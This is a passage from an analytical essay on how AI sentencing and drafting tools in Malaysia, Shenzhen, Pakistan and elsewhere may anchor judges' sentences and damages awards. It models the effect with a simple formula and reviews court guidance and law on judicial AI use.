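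In July 2021 the courts announced that they would extend AI-assisted sentencing to Peninsular Malaysia in phases. The recommendations there are based on past sentences in Sabah and Sarawak, the two states on Borneo where the courts first used the tool. Using the same past sentences should make sentencing more consistent across the country. But if courts in Sabah and Sarawak have been unusually severe or lenient about some offence, judges elsewhere now start from recommendations that reflect this.

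Malaysia describes the recommendations as non-binding, and the few reported cases bear this out:

| Case | Offence | Tool's proposal | Trial court's sentence | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Denis v Public Prosecutor* (2020) | Possessing 0.01 grams of methamphetamine | 10 months | 12 months | High Court reduced it without explanation |
| *Public Prosecutor v Adrian Kheung Peng Yin* (2021) | Voluntarily causing hurt | Fine of 800 to 1,000 ringgit | Fine of 1,800 ringgit | None reported |
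| *Sukerdi bin Damit v Polis Diraja Malaysia* (2025) | Possessing 0.07 grams of methamphetamine | 10 months | 10 months | High Court upheld it |

In *Denis*, the magistrate went above the proposal to deter other offenders. In the second case, the fine was 80% above the top of the recommended range. Judges do overrule the tool, but it could still anchor them. For example, a magistrate who would have imposed 18 months without the tool might impose 12 after seeing a recommendation of 10. Three reported cases can't show how often judges depart from the tool, since most lower-court sentences are never published in the law reports.

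The tool proposed 10 months in both drug cases, although one defendant had seven times as much methamphetamine as the other. The defendants' records or other details may explain this, but it is hard for a defence lawyer to find out. Hamid Ismail, whose client was sentenced with the tool's help in a Sabah court, was uneasy that courts were using it before lawyers, judges and the public fully understood it, according to The Star's *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice*.

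In *Sukerdi*, the defendant argued on appeal that the recommended 10 months was excessive. The High Court replied that the magistrate had applied the right principles and considered everything relevant. This kind of review is normal, but it would rarely catch anchoring. A judge can consider all the right factors and still set a sentence two months higher because of a number on the screen, and that sentence will usually be within the normal range.

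### Shenzhen's drafting system

The courts of Shenzhen, a city of about 17 million people in southern China, launched a system based on large language models in June 2024 and have used it in 95% of civil, commercial and administrative cases. Newsgd's *China's local judicial systems embrace AI to improve efficiency* reports that the system analyses the facts of a case, identifies the disputed issues, finds precedents and writes reasoning for the judgment. During hearings it records what the parties say and points out ambiguities. It takes less than five minutes to prepare a document that used to take an hour. Judges review and change the drafts, and remain responsible for the ruling.

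Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, describe a process in which the judge makes a decision, the model writes reasons for it, and the judge revises those reasons. This order should protect judges from anchoring on the model's figure, because they choose their own before the model writes anything about the outcome.

Having the judge decide before the model drafts the reasons gives less protection against the parties' figures. For example, a plaintiff's claim of 500,000 yuan might lead a judge who would otherwise have awarded 200,000 to decide on 300,000. The model then writes fluent reasons for 300,000, and reading them may make the judge more confident in the inflated number. Liu and Li propose that this process can amplify errors by reinforcing what judges already believe, but their experiment with real judges gave mixed evidence.

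Judges in Shenzhen also see some of the model's work before they decide. Fu Luqi, a senior judge there, said the system had prompted her to ask more pointed questions and had found inconsistencies in the loan agreements and interest rates in one dispute. That probably improved the hearing. But the precedents and the list of disputed issues can show a judge numbers before the first decision.

Liu and Li expect the pattern to last however good the models get, because judges will still be accountable for the judgment. Luo's account gives some reason to doubt this. Luo describes experimental systems that draft whole judgments, including the verdict, from templates. Judges in one Jiangsu court called their platform "multiple-choice justice", since it has them choose among outcomes that the software has already written.

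The figures from Shenzhen measure speed. From July to September 2024, the city's courts concluded 87,000 civil and commercial cases, 31% more than a year earlier. *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng, 2026) reports that each judge handled 744 cases on average in 2025, 249 more than the year before. *In Shenzhen, AI improves court performance by 50 per cent* (AsiaNews, 2026) gives a national average of 354 cases per judge for 2024. Courts in dozens more Chinese cities are due to get the system.

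The court reported these numbers itself, without a comparison group. A judge's caseload also depends on how many people sue and how many judges share the work. The baseline is uncertain too. The court's comparison implies 495 cases per judge in 2024, but Newsgd reported nearly 600 that year. The two may count cases differently, but if the baseline was 600, the increase would be about 25%, half of what the court reports.

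A judge with 744 cases a year has about three per working day, which leaves little time to question a draft or form an independent view of a sum. In the large preregistered experiment, anchoring was stronger under mental load. If the system mainly lets courts give each judge more cases, it could increase anchoring even when the model never proposes a number.

### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

The strongest evidence on any of these tools comes from *Courts of Tomorrow* (2026), in which Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash ran a randomised trial with 1,559 trial judges from 118 district courts in Pakistan. They built a chatbot called JudgeGPT on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. For each question, the software searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes by keyword and adds the ten best-matching passages to the prompt. The answer cites those passages in footnotes so the judge can check them.

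Of the judges, 1,197 got JudgeGPT and six lectures on how to use it in court work, 180 got JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology, and 182 got only the general course. Compared with the judges who had no access to JudgeGPT, those who got the lectures sent about 212 more prompts each, and those who got JudgeGPT with the general course sent about 25 more.

Mehmood and colleagues then compared districts, because Pakistan's court records don't give results for individual judges. In the median district, about 20% of judges belonged to the first group to receive JudgeGPT and the lectures. Having this share rather than none led to an estimated 1,848 more resolved cases a year, or 6.3% of the average district's total. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1%.

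The 6.3% estimate is less reliable than one would expect from a randomised study. Judges volunteered for the courses, so a district's share of treated judges partly reflects how many signed up, and the records cover only one year after the first lectures. The paper's summary statistics also list that share with an average of 1.68 and a maximum of 48, although a share can't exceed 1. The table may contain the wrong variable, but if these values were used in the calculation, correcting them could change the estimate a lot.

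The trial measured resolved cases, appeals, judges' attitudes and use of AI, and features of the written opinions such as length, readability, quality and biased language. It did not measure sentences or awards, so it can't show whether JudgeGPT changed prison terms or damages. The appeal rate is a poor substitute, since someone whose sentence is two months longer because of a number in a draft has no way of knowing that, and so no particular reason to appeal.

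The chat logs show what judges wanted from the tool:

| Task | Average share of a judge's conversations |
|---|---|
| General questions about the law | 40% |
| Improving text the judge had written | 17% |
| Writing new text | 15% |
| Finding statutes and precedents | 12% |
| Deciding what the ruling should be | 8% |
| Summarising a document or answering questions about it | 4% |

Judges used JudgeGPT mainly to understand the law and to get help with writing. A separate classification measured how much of the judicial work they handed over. In about 18% of conversations, the judge asked the model to decide the outcome, supply the reasoning or draft the opinion with little guidance beyond the facts. One judge described two brothers' dispute over their late father's business and asked "what should be the fate of case?"

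The lectures steered judges towards using the model to improve and summarise text, and away from asking it general legal questions, where it is more likely to invent something. This is sensible advice for avoiding false citations, but it may not reduce anchoring, because a summary can repeat a party's figure.

Mehmood and colleagues may already have the data for a first test. They collected roughly 4,000 opinions that participating judges wrote before and after the trial began. Where an opinion states both the claim and the award, researchers could check whether awards moved closer to claims among judges who had JudgeGPT. The judges submitted the opinions as part of the courses, so they may not be typical of the judges' work, but the comparison would take little work.

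### What US judges use

US federal judges make their own rules about AI in their chambers, so use varies widely. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 502 judges, randomly sampled from the 1,738 in the main types of federal court, and 112 replied. The research team included Judge Rodriguez, who set the damages in the Sutherland Springs case.

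More than 60% of the judges who replied had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% used one daily or weekly, and about a fifth said "rarely". The researchers warn that judges with strong views on AI may have been more or less likely to answer, which could matter a great deal because only 22% replied. The 69 users who replied are 14% of the judges in the sample, so the true share of users in the sample could be anywhere from 14%, if none of the other judges used AI, to 91%, if all of them did. It is probably much nearer to 60% than to either extreme, but the survey can't establish that.

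Legal research was the most common use, reported by 30% of judges, followed by reviewing documents at 15.5%. Neither task involves asking for a sentence or a damages figure, but the judge may see one while doing either. Judges preferred products made for lawyers, such as the AI tools in the legal database Westlaw, to the general chatbots that most audits have tested.

A judge may also receive AI output without knowing it. Almost 40% of judges said that other people in their chambers used AI for legal research, and about a quarter had no official policy on its use. The Law Reporters' *Majority of US Federal Judges Now Use Artificial Intelligence, Study Shows* (2026) notes that two judges admitted in 2025 that their staff had used AI to help prepare orders that contained mistakes. Checking citations can catch a wrong one, but it doesn't reveal that a list of real awards is one-sided.

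### What a log of both figures could show

Some courts already store part of the data researchers would need to measure anchoring. The Jiangsu platform compares its prediction with the judge's sentence, JudgeGPT keeps its chat histories, and the president of the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court says its system makes the whole process traceable. A useful log would record the parties' demands, the software version, the figure it proposed, when the judge first saw that figure, any figure the judge had written down before then, the final figure, and the result of any appeal.

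The simplest way to use such a log is to count how often the final figure equals the proposed one. But like Shanghai's acceptance rates, this count can't separate anchoring from good prediction, because an accurate proposal would match the judge's figure even without influencing it. To detect anchoring, researchers need proposals that changed for reasons unrelated to the case, and some such changes happen in ordinary court work.

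Typing errors offer one way to test whether a proposed sentence influences the judge. If a clerk in Malaysia enters 0.7 grams instead of 0.07, the AI may propose a higher sentence although the crime is the same, and researchers can check whether the judge's sentence rises too. The study of Maryland's sentencing worksheets used mistakes this way.

Software updates can also be used to measure anchoring. Suppose an update raises the average proposal for a common type of theft from 10 months to 13, and judges' average sentence for it rises from 11 months to 12.2. The average sentence rose by 1.2 months when the average proposal rose by 3, so the anchoring index is 0.4. Researchers would have to check that sentences for offences the update did not affect stayed the same over those weeks, in case judges were becoming harsher in general.

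Jiangsu's warnings offer a way to tell anchoring from pressure to avoid a warning. If the platform predicts 20 months and warns about any sentence above 24, judges who only want to avoid the warning will impose 23 or 24 when they would have preferred 30, so sentences would pile up at or just below 24. Anchoring should pull sentences towards 20 without producing a pile at 24. The log could well show both patterns.

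Where judges record a figure before seeing the software's, the log can also be used to calculate the weight of advice in each case. Shenzhen's procedure is already close to this, since the judge decides before the model writes the reasons. Saving that first decision would show how often the figure changes afterwards, and whether it moves towards or away from the plaintiff's claim.

Logging can also affect judges' decisions, because judges may depart from the software less often if they know their superiors can see every departure. Luo reports this of courts with deviation alerts. Courts could reduce this risk by giving researchers the records without judges' names and by not using the records in promotion decisions.

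## Whether assistance strengthens or weakens the pull of a number

Language models could move awards closer to what plaintiffs ask for or further away, and no court has published data that would settle which. A short illustrative formula, with invented dollar figures, shows what the answer depends on.

### A formula for an assisted award

Suppose a judge who had heard no figure would award b, and the plaintiff demands D. A judge working alone moves a share h of the way from b to D. A language model that reads the same file moves a share m. The judge then averages the two results, giving the model's figure a weight w and their own figure the rest. The assisted award is

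b + [(1 − w)h + wm](D − b)

The part in square brackets is the total pull of the demand. It is also the anchoring index, because each extra dollar in the demand adds that fraction of a dollar to the award.

Let b be $400,000, D $2 million, h 0.3 and w 0.5. The gap between b and D is $1.6 million, so the judge alone awards $400,000 + 0.3 × $1.6 million = $880,000. With assistance, the award depends on m:

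| Model's share of the gap (m) | Total pull | Assisted award |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (blind prompt) | 0.15 | $640,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | $720,000 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | $880,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | $1,040,000 |

The total pull can also be written as h + w(m − h), so assistance weakens the pull only if m is below h. The weight w changes the size of the effect but not its direction. A judge who trusts the model more therefore ends up further from the demand if the demand pulls the model less than it pulls the judge, and closer if it pulls the model more. Even a blind prompt leaves half of the original pull in this example, because the judge has still heard the demand.

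Some experts roughly average a machine's estimate with their own. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then do it again two weeks later with an AI's estimate in view. In the final answers, the experts' own earlier figures had a weight of about 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. The AI's weight rose when the experts had little time. Rosbach and colleagues also cite an average weight of 0.30 for advice in general and 0.54 for family doctors who used AI to assess cancer risk.

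If m is 0.5, raising w from 0.30 to 0.54 raises the award from $976,000 to about $1,053,000, a much smaller change than the $320,000 between m = 0.1 and m = 0.5. Nobody has measured w for a judge reading a draft judgment, though the review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggests that it is low for risk scores.

### A weaker pull can make the award worse

The formula treats b only as a starting point. A demand can contain information, so the right award may lie somewhere between b and the demand. If a fifth of the gap is justified, the right award in the example is $720,000. The judge alone then awards $160,000 too much, the judge with a blind model awards $80,000 too little, and the judge with a model at m = 0.1 awards the right amount. If three-tenths of the gap is justified, the judge alone awards the right amount, and any model that resists the demand better than the judge does makes the award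 worse.

It is uncertain how much information real claims contain, but data from the European Court of Human Rights offer some evidence. In a side test, Pu and colleagues gave two AI agents the applicants' claims, which their main tests withheld, together with the Court's own reasoning about compensation. The agents' average errors fell by about half, from €18,220 to €8,810 for one of them. The reasoning often reveals whether the Court awarded anything at all, so the claims can't explain the whole improvement. Pu and colleagues add that a claim can work as a practical ceiling on the award as well as an anchor. A blind prompt would withhold that ceiling from the model.

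### Less scatter, but one shared mistake

The formula describes a single judge, but judges differ. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) fitted decision rules to individual judges' rulings and found that one judge's rules often failed to predict another's decisions, although some pairs of judges were fairly similar. A language model that gives every judge the same figure would reduce these differences.

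Suppose judges' own awards for one type of injury average out to the right sum, with a standard deviation of $200,000, and the model's figure is always $100,000 too high. If judges give that figure a weight w of one half, the model's error e raises the average award by w × e, or $50,000, and the standard deviation halves to $100,000. The typical error, measured as the square root of the average squared error, falls from $200,000 to about $112,000. On this measure, judges do better with the model unless its error exceeds about $346,000.

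But the errors that remain no longer cancel out. Over 1,000 cases, the judges' independent mistakes would typically leave the total about $6 million too high or too low. A mistake they all took from the model would add $50 million, always at the same side's expense. It would also be harder to notice, because the awards would look unusually consistent to a lawyer comparing them.

Letting each judge choose a different company's model may not prevent this, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Better models may therefore make smaller errors that are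 still just as likely to be shared.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, whereas Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as usual among people. Averaging three equally good estimates with a correlation of 0.77 reduces the typical error by only about 8%, compared with about 32% at a correlation of 0.2. Some of the correlation comes from the measure, since all forecasters who think an event unlikely are wrong in the same direction when it happens. Even allowing for that, averaging three models reduces error much less than averaging three independent opinions.

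Language models sometimes agree with each other because they are right. For example, Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, removed a negotiated term from real contracts and asked readers to predict it. Experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time and language models 88%, and models from different developers kept giving the same answer. The models were nearly perfect when the missing term was commercially normal but right only about 60% of the time when the parties had agreed on something unusual. In damages, the equivalent of an unusual term is a plaintiff whose injury matters for an uncommon reason, and a judge's own view is most valuable in such a case.

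Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that everyone using the same algorithm is less harmful than many scholars think. Much of their argument concerns hiring, where if there are 90 jobs for 100 applicants, ten people miss out whether or not firms share an algorithm. This defence doesn't apply to courts, because there is no fixed pool of damages or prison months, and a shared error can make everybody's award too low. But their point that discrimination is easier to detect and correct when a single algorithm determines the outcomes does apply. A court that knew its model's figures were $100,000 too high could subtract that amount, but it couldn't do this with 50 judges who err in different ways.

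They accept that a shared algorithm loses the benefit of combining independent views, and suggest packaging many algorithms into one, though they doubt whether this is practical. The correlations Kim and Spiro found are a further reason for doubt, at least if all the algorithms are language models.

### Seeing the model's figure first

The formula assumes that the judge reaches a figure before reading the model's. If the judge reads the model's figure first, it also shifts the judge's own figure. If this shift covers a share q of the gap between the model's figure and the one the judge would have reached independently, the model's actual weight is w + (1 − w)q. With w = 0.5 and q = 0.3, that weight is 0.65, although the judge believes that both opinions count equally. The award for m = 0.5 rises from $1,040,000 to $1,088,000.

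An experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026) supports the idea that order matters. Some participants saw a number, then read background information and made an estimate, while others read the background before seeing the number. The researchers divided each estimate's distance from the number by the true value's distance from it, so a lower ratio means a stronger pull. The ratio was 0.51 when the number came first and 0.68 when the background came first. The questions had true answers, unlike an award for pain, so the difference may not be the same size in court.

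Judges who settle on a figure before seeing the model's are protected from the model's influence but not from that of the demand, which they have read and the model has also been given. The model's figure is independent of the demand only if the prompt leaves the demand out.

### When awards become training data

Later models can learn from today's awards. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this a model feedback loop, in which a model's training data depend on decisions people made using its earlier predictions. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) describes the classic case, in which software sends officers to areas with many recorded crimes. The officers record more crimes there because that is where they are, so the software sends even more officers.

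The error in a damages loop can instead shrink. Suppose again that a model is $100,000 too high and that judges give it a weight of 0.5, so the awards are $50,000 too high. If the next model learns only from those awards, it is $50,000 too high, the next awards are $25,000 too high, and the error gradually disappears. This happens because the judges still have their own view of the right sum. If they also learn the going rate from recent awards, their own view is $50,000 too high as well, and the error becomes permanent.

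Demands can also feed the loop. If the award in each round becomes the starting point b for the next, and plaintiffs keep demanding $2 million, a total pull of 0.2 raises the award from $720,000 to $976,000 and then to about $1,181,000. By the second round, the assisted award exceeds the $880,000 that one unassisted judge would have awarded at the start. But awards by unassisted judges who learned only from earlier awards would rise faster, because their pull is 0.3. The common law has always had this loop, since lawyers cite past awards. A language model could spread each round's awards to every court at once, rather than only to the judges who happen to read them.

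This example exaggerates, because defence figures, appeals and caps all hold awards down. None of these papers measured a loop in court awards, but *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives a legal example of the risk, in which a bias against consumers in models used for legal work could grow if their output trains later models.

### AI and the size of the demand

The formula treats the demand as fixed, but lawyers can use AI to choose it. If assistance reduces the total pull from 0.3 to 0.2, the award falls from $880,000 to $720,000. If the plaintiff's lawyer then raises the demand from $2 million to $2.8 million, the award returns to $880,000.

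Personal injury lawyers have adopted these tools quickly. ABA Journal reports that 37% of them use generative AI at work, compared with 31% of all lawyers. It also reports that EvenUp, whose software helps draft demand letters, values itself at more than $2 billion. According to *Every Claims Letter is Now a Litigation Risk*, an article on the insurance trade site Coverager, the software also calculates settlement ranges from legal databases. In Cox (2026), *How large language models are leveling the personal injury playing field*, the Missouri lawyer Amy Collignon Gunn says that her firm uses AI to prepare for trial but not for demand letters.

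Insurers say the effect is already visible in what they pay. Bahnsen (2026), in *Auto Claims Payout Trends in the Age of Generative AI*, reports that the average payout for a bodily injury claim in personal car insurance rose by 21% in two years. The average medical expenses that claimants submitted rose from about $24,300 in early 2023 to $32,300 in early 2026, although the number of procedures and the length of treatment changed little. Bahnsen works for CCC, which sells software to insurers, but writes that the timing "does not establish causation". Medical prices, the involvement of more lawyers and newer treatments were also pushing costs up.

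Bahnsen also told Jergler (2026), for *Bodily Injury Is Now A Big Share of Auto Claims Payouts*, that work on a demand now takes hours instead of days. Faster work is a more convincing effect of AI than a higher price for each claim. It would let firms bring more claims and support them with better evidence. If a judge sees an injury in a well-organised file that a poor one would have hidden, b rises, and anchoring is not the cause of the higher award.

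Rabb (2026), in *The Big Data/AI 'Revolution' Is Driving up Verdicts, Settlements*, quotes insurers and defence lawyers who blame AI and online mock juries of up to 1,200 people for rising awards. They have an obvious interest in this explanation, and the article does not compare cases with and without the tools. Still, a firm could use such a panel to run anchoring experiments commercially, showing different demands to different groups and picking the one that produced the highest awards.

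People without lawyers are using AI too. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found that the share of federal civil plaintiffs who represent themselves rose from 11.3% before ChatGPT's release to 16.9% after it. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) found that cases with a self-represented party grew by 62% between fiscal years 2019 and 2025, while cases in which everyone had a lawyer fell by 3%. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine, a firm that advises businesses, complain of polished settlement demands with little substance (Mohamed and Curran, *When AI-Generated Letters, Complaints, and Claims Become Litigation Pressure*, 2026). Lawyers also told Law360 that AI gives their own clients unrealistic expectations (*How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*).

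Neither study of court filings recorded how much the plaintiffs asked for, so neither can show that AI raises demands. Cohen-Sasson found that courts dismissed 61.1% of the complaints whose style suggested AI drafting, compared with 53.6% of similar complaints without those signs, and that plaintiffs who filed the suspected AI complaints won no more often. A demand in a dismissed case can't anchor an award, but it could still anchor a settlement if the defendant prefers paying to fighting.

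Insurers have their own valuation tools. Verisk's *How insurers can improve demand package review results for injury claims* recommends systems that compare a new claim with the insurer's past ones so that sums for pain and suffering are consistent. Countiss, Tipper-McWhorter and Farish (2026), in *AI and Damages*, a paper for Texas lawyers, write that people see the resulting settlement range as more objective, and that it sometimes limits what an adjuster may offer. Their source is a law firm's website, so it is unclear how common such limits are. Where they exist, the adjuster's w is close to 1.

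These tools can also start a feedback loop. Countiss and colleagues warn that a system may undervalue claims from groups that settled for less in the past because they were at a disadvantage, and each low settlement then becomes one of the past claims with which the system compares new ones. If a case goes to trial, the defence may adopt the insurer's range as its figure. The plaintiff's figure may also come from software, and the judge may ask a third system to help choose between the two.

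### The case that AI weakens anchoring

In most of the courtroom experiments, legal professionals' decisions moved by about a third of the difference between two demands. A judge who has read a claim for $2 million can't forget it, but a clerk can remove it from a model's prompt in seconds. Before using a model, a court can also measure its m by running the same file thousands of times, and reject it if it follows demands too closely, which would be impossible with judges.

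Models have also ignored some things they should ignore. A sympathetic defendant did not sway GPT-4o in a case where one did sway professional judges, and Posner and Saran report that other leading models behaved similarly when they repeated the experiment. Imperatrice and colleagues found that dice pulled Jev about an eighth as strongly as they pulled lawyers. If a model resists real demands as well as Jev resisted the dice, its m is far below any plausible h. Judges would then be better off giving the model more weight, with the added benefit that their awards would differ less.

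Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, argues more generally that algorithms can counteract or even eliminate human biases because they do not use mental shortcuts. This is more convincing for the statistical algorithms Sunstein has in mind than for language models. A program that predicts from ten chosen facts can't respond to the plaintiff's demand unless the demand is one of them, whereas a language model responds to whatever is in its prompt.

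### The case that AI adds an anchor

The evidence for a low m comes mostly from tests with irrelevant numbers and questions with known answers, and a plausible demand may influence a model much more. Telling the model to ignore the demand may not help, since Kapetanovic and colleagues got mixed results from such warnings. Courts can't easily leave the demand out of the prompt either, because it appears throughout the pleadings and the judge has to address it.

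Even if m is zero, the model still gives the judge a number, which has its own anchoring effect. If the model's figure is $150,000 too high for reasons nobody knows, the judge moves towards it by w × $150,000. The parties can attack each other's figures in court, but they may never learn that this one exists. Every judge who uses the product moves in the same direction.

Assistance could also change h itself. It might fall if judges spend the time they save on the evidence, or rise if courts use that time to assign them more cases.

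### What would decide between them

The two cases make different predictions about things that researchers could measure:

| Measurement | If AI weakens anchoring | If AI adds an anchor |
|---|---|---|
| m and h for the same demand in the same case file | m is well below h | m is close to h or above it |
| The model's error when the prompt contains no demand | Small, and different in each product | Large, or similar in all products |
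| The judge's shift after reading the model's figure | Large only when the figure is sound | Equally large when the figure is wrong |
| The model's response to an informative demand, compared with a random number | Much stronger | About the same |

For the last of these, Jhang measures source selectivity, the anchoring index for a figure from a reliable source minus the index for a random number. Two legal products might both move 30% of the way towards a prosecutor's demand, while one moves only 2% of the way towards a random number and the other moves 30%. Their selectivities would be 0.28 and zero. The formula would give both the same m, but only the first would be treating the demand as evidence.

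## Safeguards in judicial guidance and law

Most rules on AI in court forbid judges from letting a machine decide a case. Few cover a judge who asks a model for a figure, considers it and then decides, which is the situation where anchoring occurs. The rules range from binding EU law to advice that judges need not follow.

### England and Wales

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) advises judges, clerks and other court staff. Judges are personally responsible for whatever appears in their name and must read the underlying documents. The judiciary accepts AI for summaries and administrative work but does not recommend it for legal research or analysis, because public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". The guidance has no rule on using AI to propose a sentence or damages, and mentions neither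 anchoring nor automation bias. Asking a chatbot for a suitable sentence presumably counts as legal analysis, so the judiciary discourages it but does not forbid it.

The guidance also suggests using AI tools for "non-definitive confirmation". That is sensible for a point of law, which the judge can look up, but risky for a figure. If the judge and the model have read the same demand, they may agree only because it anchored them both.

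The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* followed on 9 October 2026 and left the 2025 guidance in place. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) reports that judges must now review, verify and approve every AI output they use in judicial work, and may use only approved tools with web access disabled. AI may not determine outcomes or replace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*.

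The duty to verify works well for summaries and citations, because a judge can check whether a case exists or a date is right, but a judge has nothing to check a suggested sentence of 36 months against. The duty to approve may make anchoring worse, because the judge starts from the model's figure, like the participants in Agudo's experiments who had to confirm or change the AI's assessment. It is also unclear when a figure displaces discretion. A judge who considers the model's 36 months and adopts it would probably deny that the figure had displaced their discretion, just as most of the lawyers who rolled dice denied that the dice had influenced them.

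The Supreme Court of Victoria, in Australia, has a firmer rule that bars its judges from using generative AI for judicial decision-making, according to The Lawyer Mag's *Victoria Supreme Court issues practice note and judicial guidelines on AI use*. That appears to rule out asking a model for a sentence, though a judge might not regard a list of comparable awards as part of the decision.

### The EU AI Act

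The AI Act is binding law, and it treats AI that helps judges interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case, as high-risk. High-risk systems are legal if their suppliers and users meet certain requirements. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* classifies software as high-risk if it drafts a judgment or suggests text for a decision based on the outcomes of similar cases, but not if it only runs keyword searches of a case database. A product that proposes an award would therefore almost certainly be high-risk, but the Act would not forbid it. The Commission's examples come from draft guidelines published in May 2026, which will not be binding even in their final form, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*.

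The current text of *Article 14* of the EU AI Act, published by the European Commission, requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or override their output, and "remain aware" of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) identifies automation bias as the only psychological bias that the Act names. A judge who raises a planned sentence from 24 months to 30 after seeing the software's figure of 36 has arguably over-relied on the output, so the rule may cover anchoring on the model's own figure. It doesn't cover anchoring on a plaintiff's claim, because the claim is not an output of the system.

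Laux and Ruschemeier see several weaknesses in the rule. It requires suppliers to make users aware of automation bias, but courts control causes of that bias such as workload and training. A supplier may think a notice on the screen is enough. The duty is also hard to enforce because proving over-reliance often requires knowing what the right decision would have been, and nobody knows that for a criminal sentence.

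The requirements do not apply yet. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as courts, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that most of the technical standards for high-risk systems are still unfinished. Public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. A court that buys a drafting tool before the start date could therefore use it for years without the safeguards if the tool's design doesn't change much.

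Whether a system is high-risk also depends on what its supplier intends it to do. A general chatbot not sold to courts may not be high-risk when a judge privately asks it for a sentence or damages figure, but a court that officially adopts it for that purpose may take on the supplier's duties.

### United States guidance

US federal judges received interim guidance on AI in July 2025. In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts describes it as general suggestions to use until a permanent policy is ready. The guidance cautions judges against delegating core functions, such as deciding cases, to AI. Because the judiciary has not published it, outsiders can't check whether it mentions anchoring or proposed sentences. InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report of a Reuters story, says that the task force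 behind the guidance has made 30 recommendations and may present more work within a year.

State rules can be stricter. The New York State Unified Court System announced an interim policy for all its courts in *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use* (2025). According to Law360's *NY State Courts Release AI Rules For Judges, Staff*, all judges and staff must follow the policy, which limits the models they may use. On decisions, the chief administrative judge says only that AI should not replace human judgment or discretion.

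California's Judicial Council approved rules in July 2025 that let each court adopt generative AI or ban it, according to Clough (2025) in *California Courts Set AI Rules Allowing Flexibility For Judges*. The binding rule covers court staff, but it covers judges only when they work outside their role of deciding cases. When judges decide cases, including when choosing a sentence or an award, a separate, advisory standard applies instead.

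### *State v. Loomis*

The best-known ruling on algorithms in sentencing is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Prosecutors had linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting, and he pleaded guilty to lesser charges, including fleeing a traffic officer. His pre-sentence report contained COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk, and the trial judge referred to them when sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of supervision. Loomis objected that he couldn't challenge the scores because the company that makes COMPAS keeps its formula secret.

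The court upheld the sentence but restricted how Wisconsin judges may use the scores. They may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must explain which other factors support the sentence. Reports that include a score must warn the judge that:

- the formula is secret
- the scores describe groups, not individuals
- nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's own population
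- some studies had raised concerns about its treatment of minority offenders
- such tools need continual monitoring and updating.

None of these warnings is about anchoring. The court forbade judges to base the length of a sentence on the score but let them read the score before choosing the length. The trial judge later said that he would have given the same sentence without it. That may be true, but a judge who has seen the score can't observe what sentence he would have chosen without it.

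*Loomis* binds only Wisconsin's courts and concerns risk scores. Its reasoning would apply more strongly to a language model that proposes a 36-month sentence, because judges can use a risk score for purposes other than setting the length of a sentence, such as choosing the conditions of supervision, while a proposed sentence has no other use.

### Brazil, China and the international guidelines

Resolution 615/2025 of Brazil's National Council of Justice binds most of the country's courts, which the council oversees. It classes AI that draws conclusions about how the law applies to particular facts as high-risk, and it explicitly includes AI that quantifies damages. It addresses the problem more directly than any of the other rules. Courts may still use high-risk tools but must monitor and audit them. The resolution also bans AI that assesses people's personality or behaviour to predict reoffending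 as a basis for judicial decisions, which would appear to exclude the way Wisconsin used COMPAS. Otherwise, AI may support judges but the decision stays with them, a position that the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix C* includes in its survey of court rules around the world.

China's Supreme People's Court issued opinions on judicial AI in December 2022. They are not legislation, but lower courts are expected to follow them. Under the opinions, AI may not decide cases in place of a judge, however advanced it becomes. Its results are for reference only, and judges may stop using it at any time. The opinions don't discuss anchoring or automation bias. They encourage tools that find similar cases, draft documents and warn when a ruling deviates from the usual outcome. Judges are free in principle to ignore the software, but if they do, they may trigger an alert and have to explain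 themselves to their superiors.

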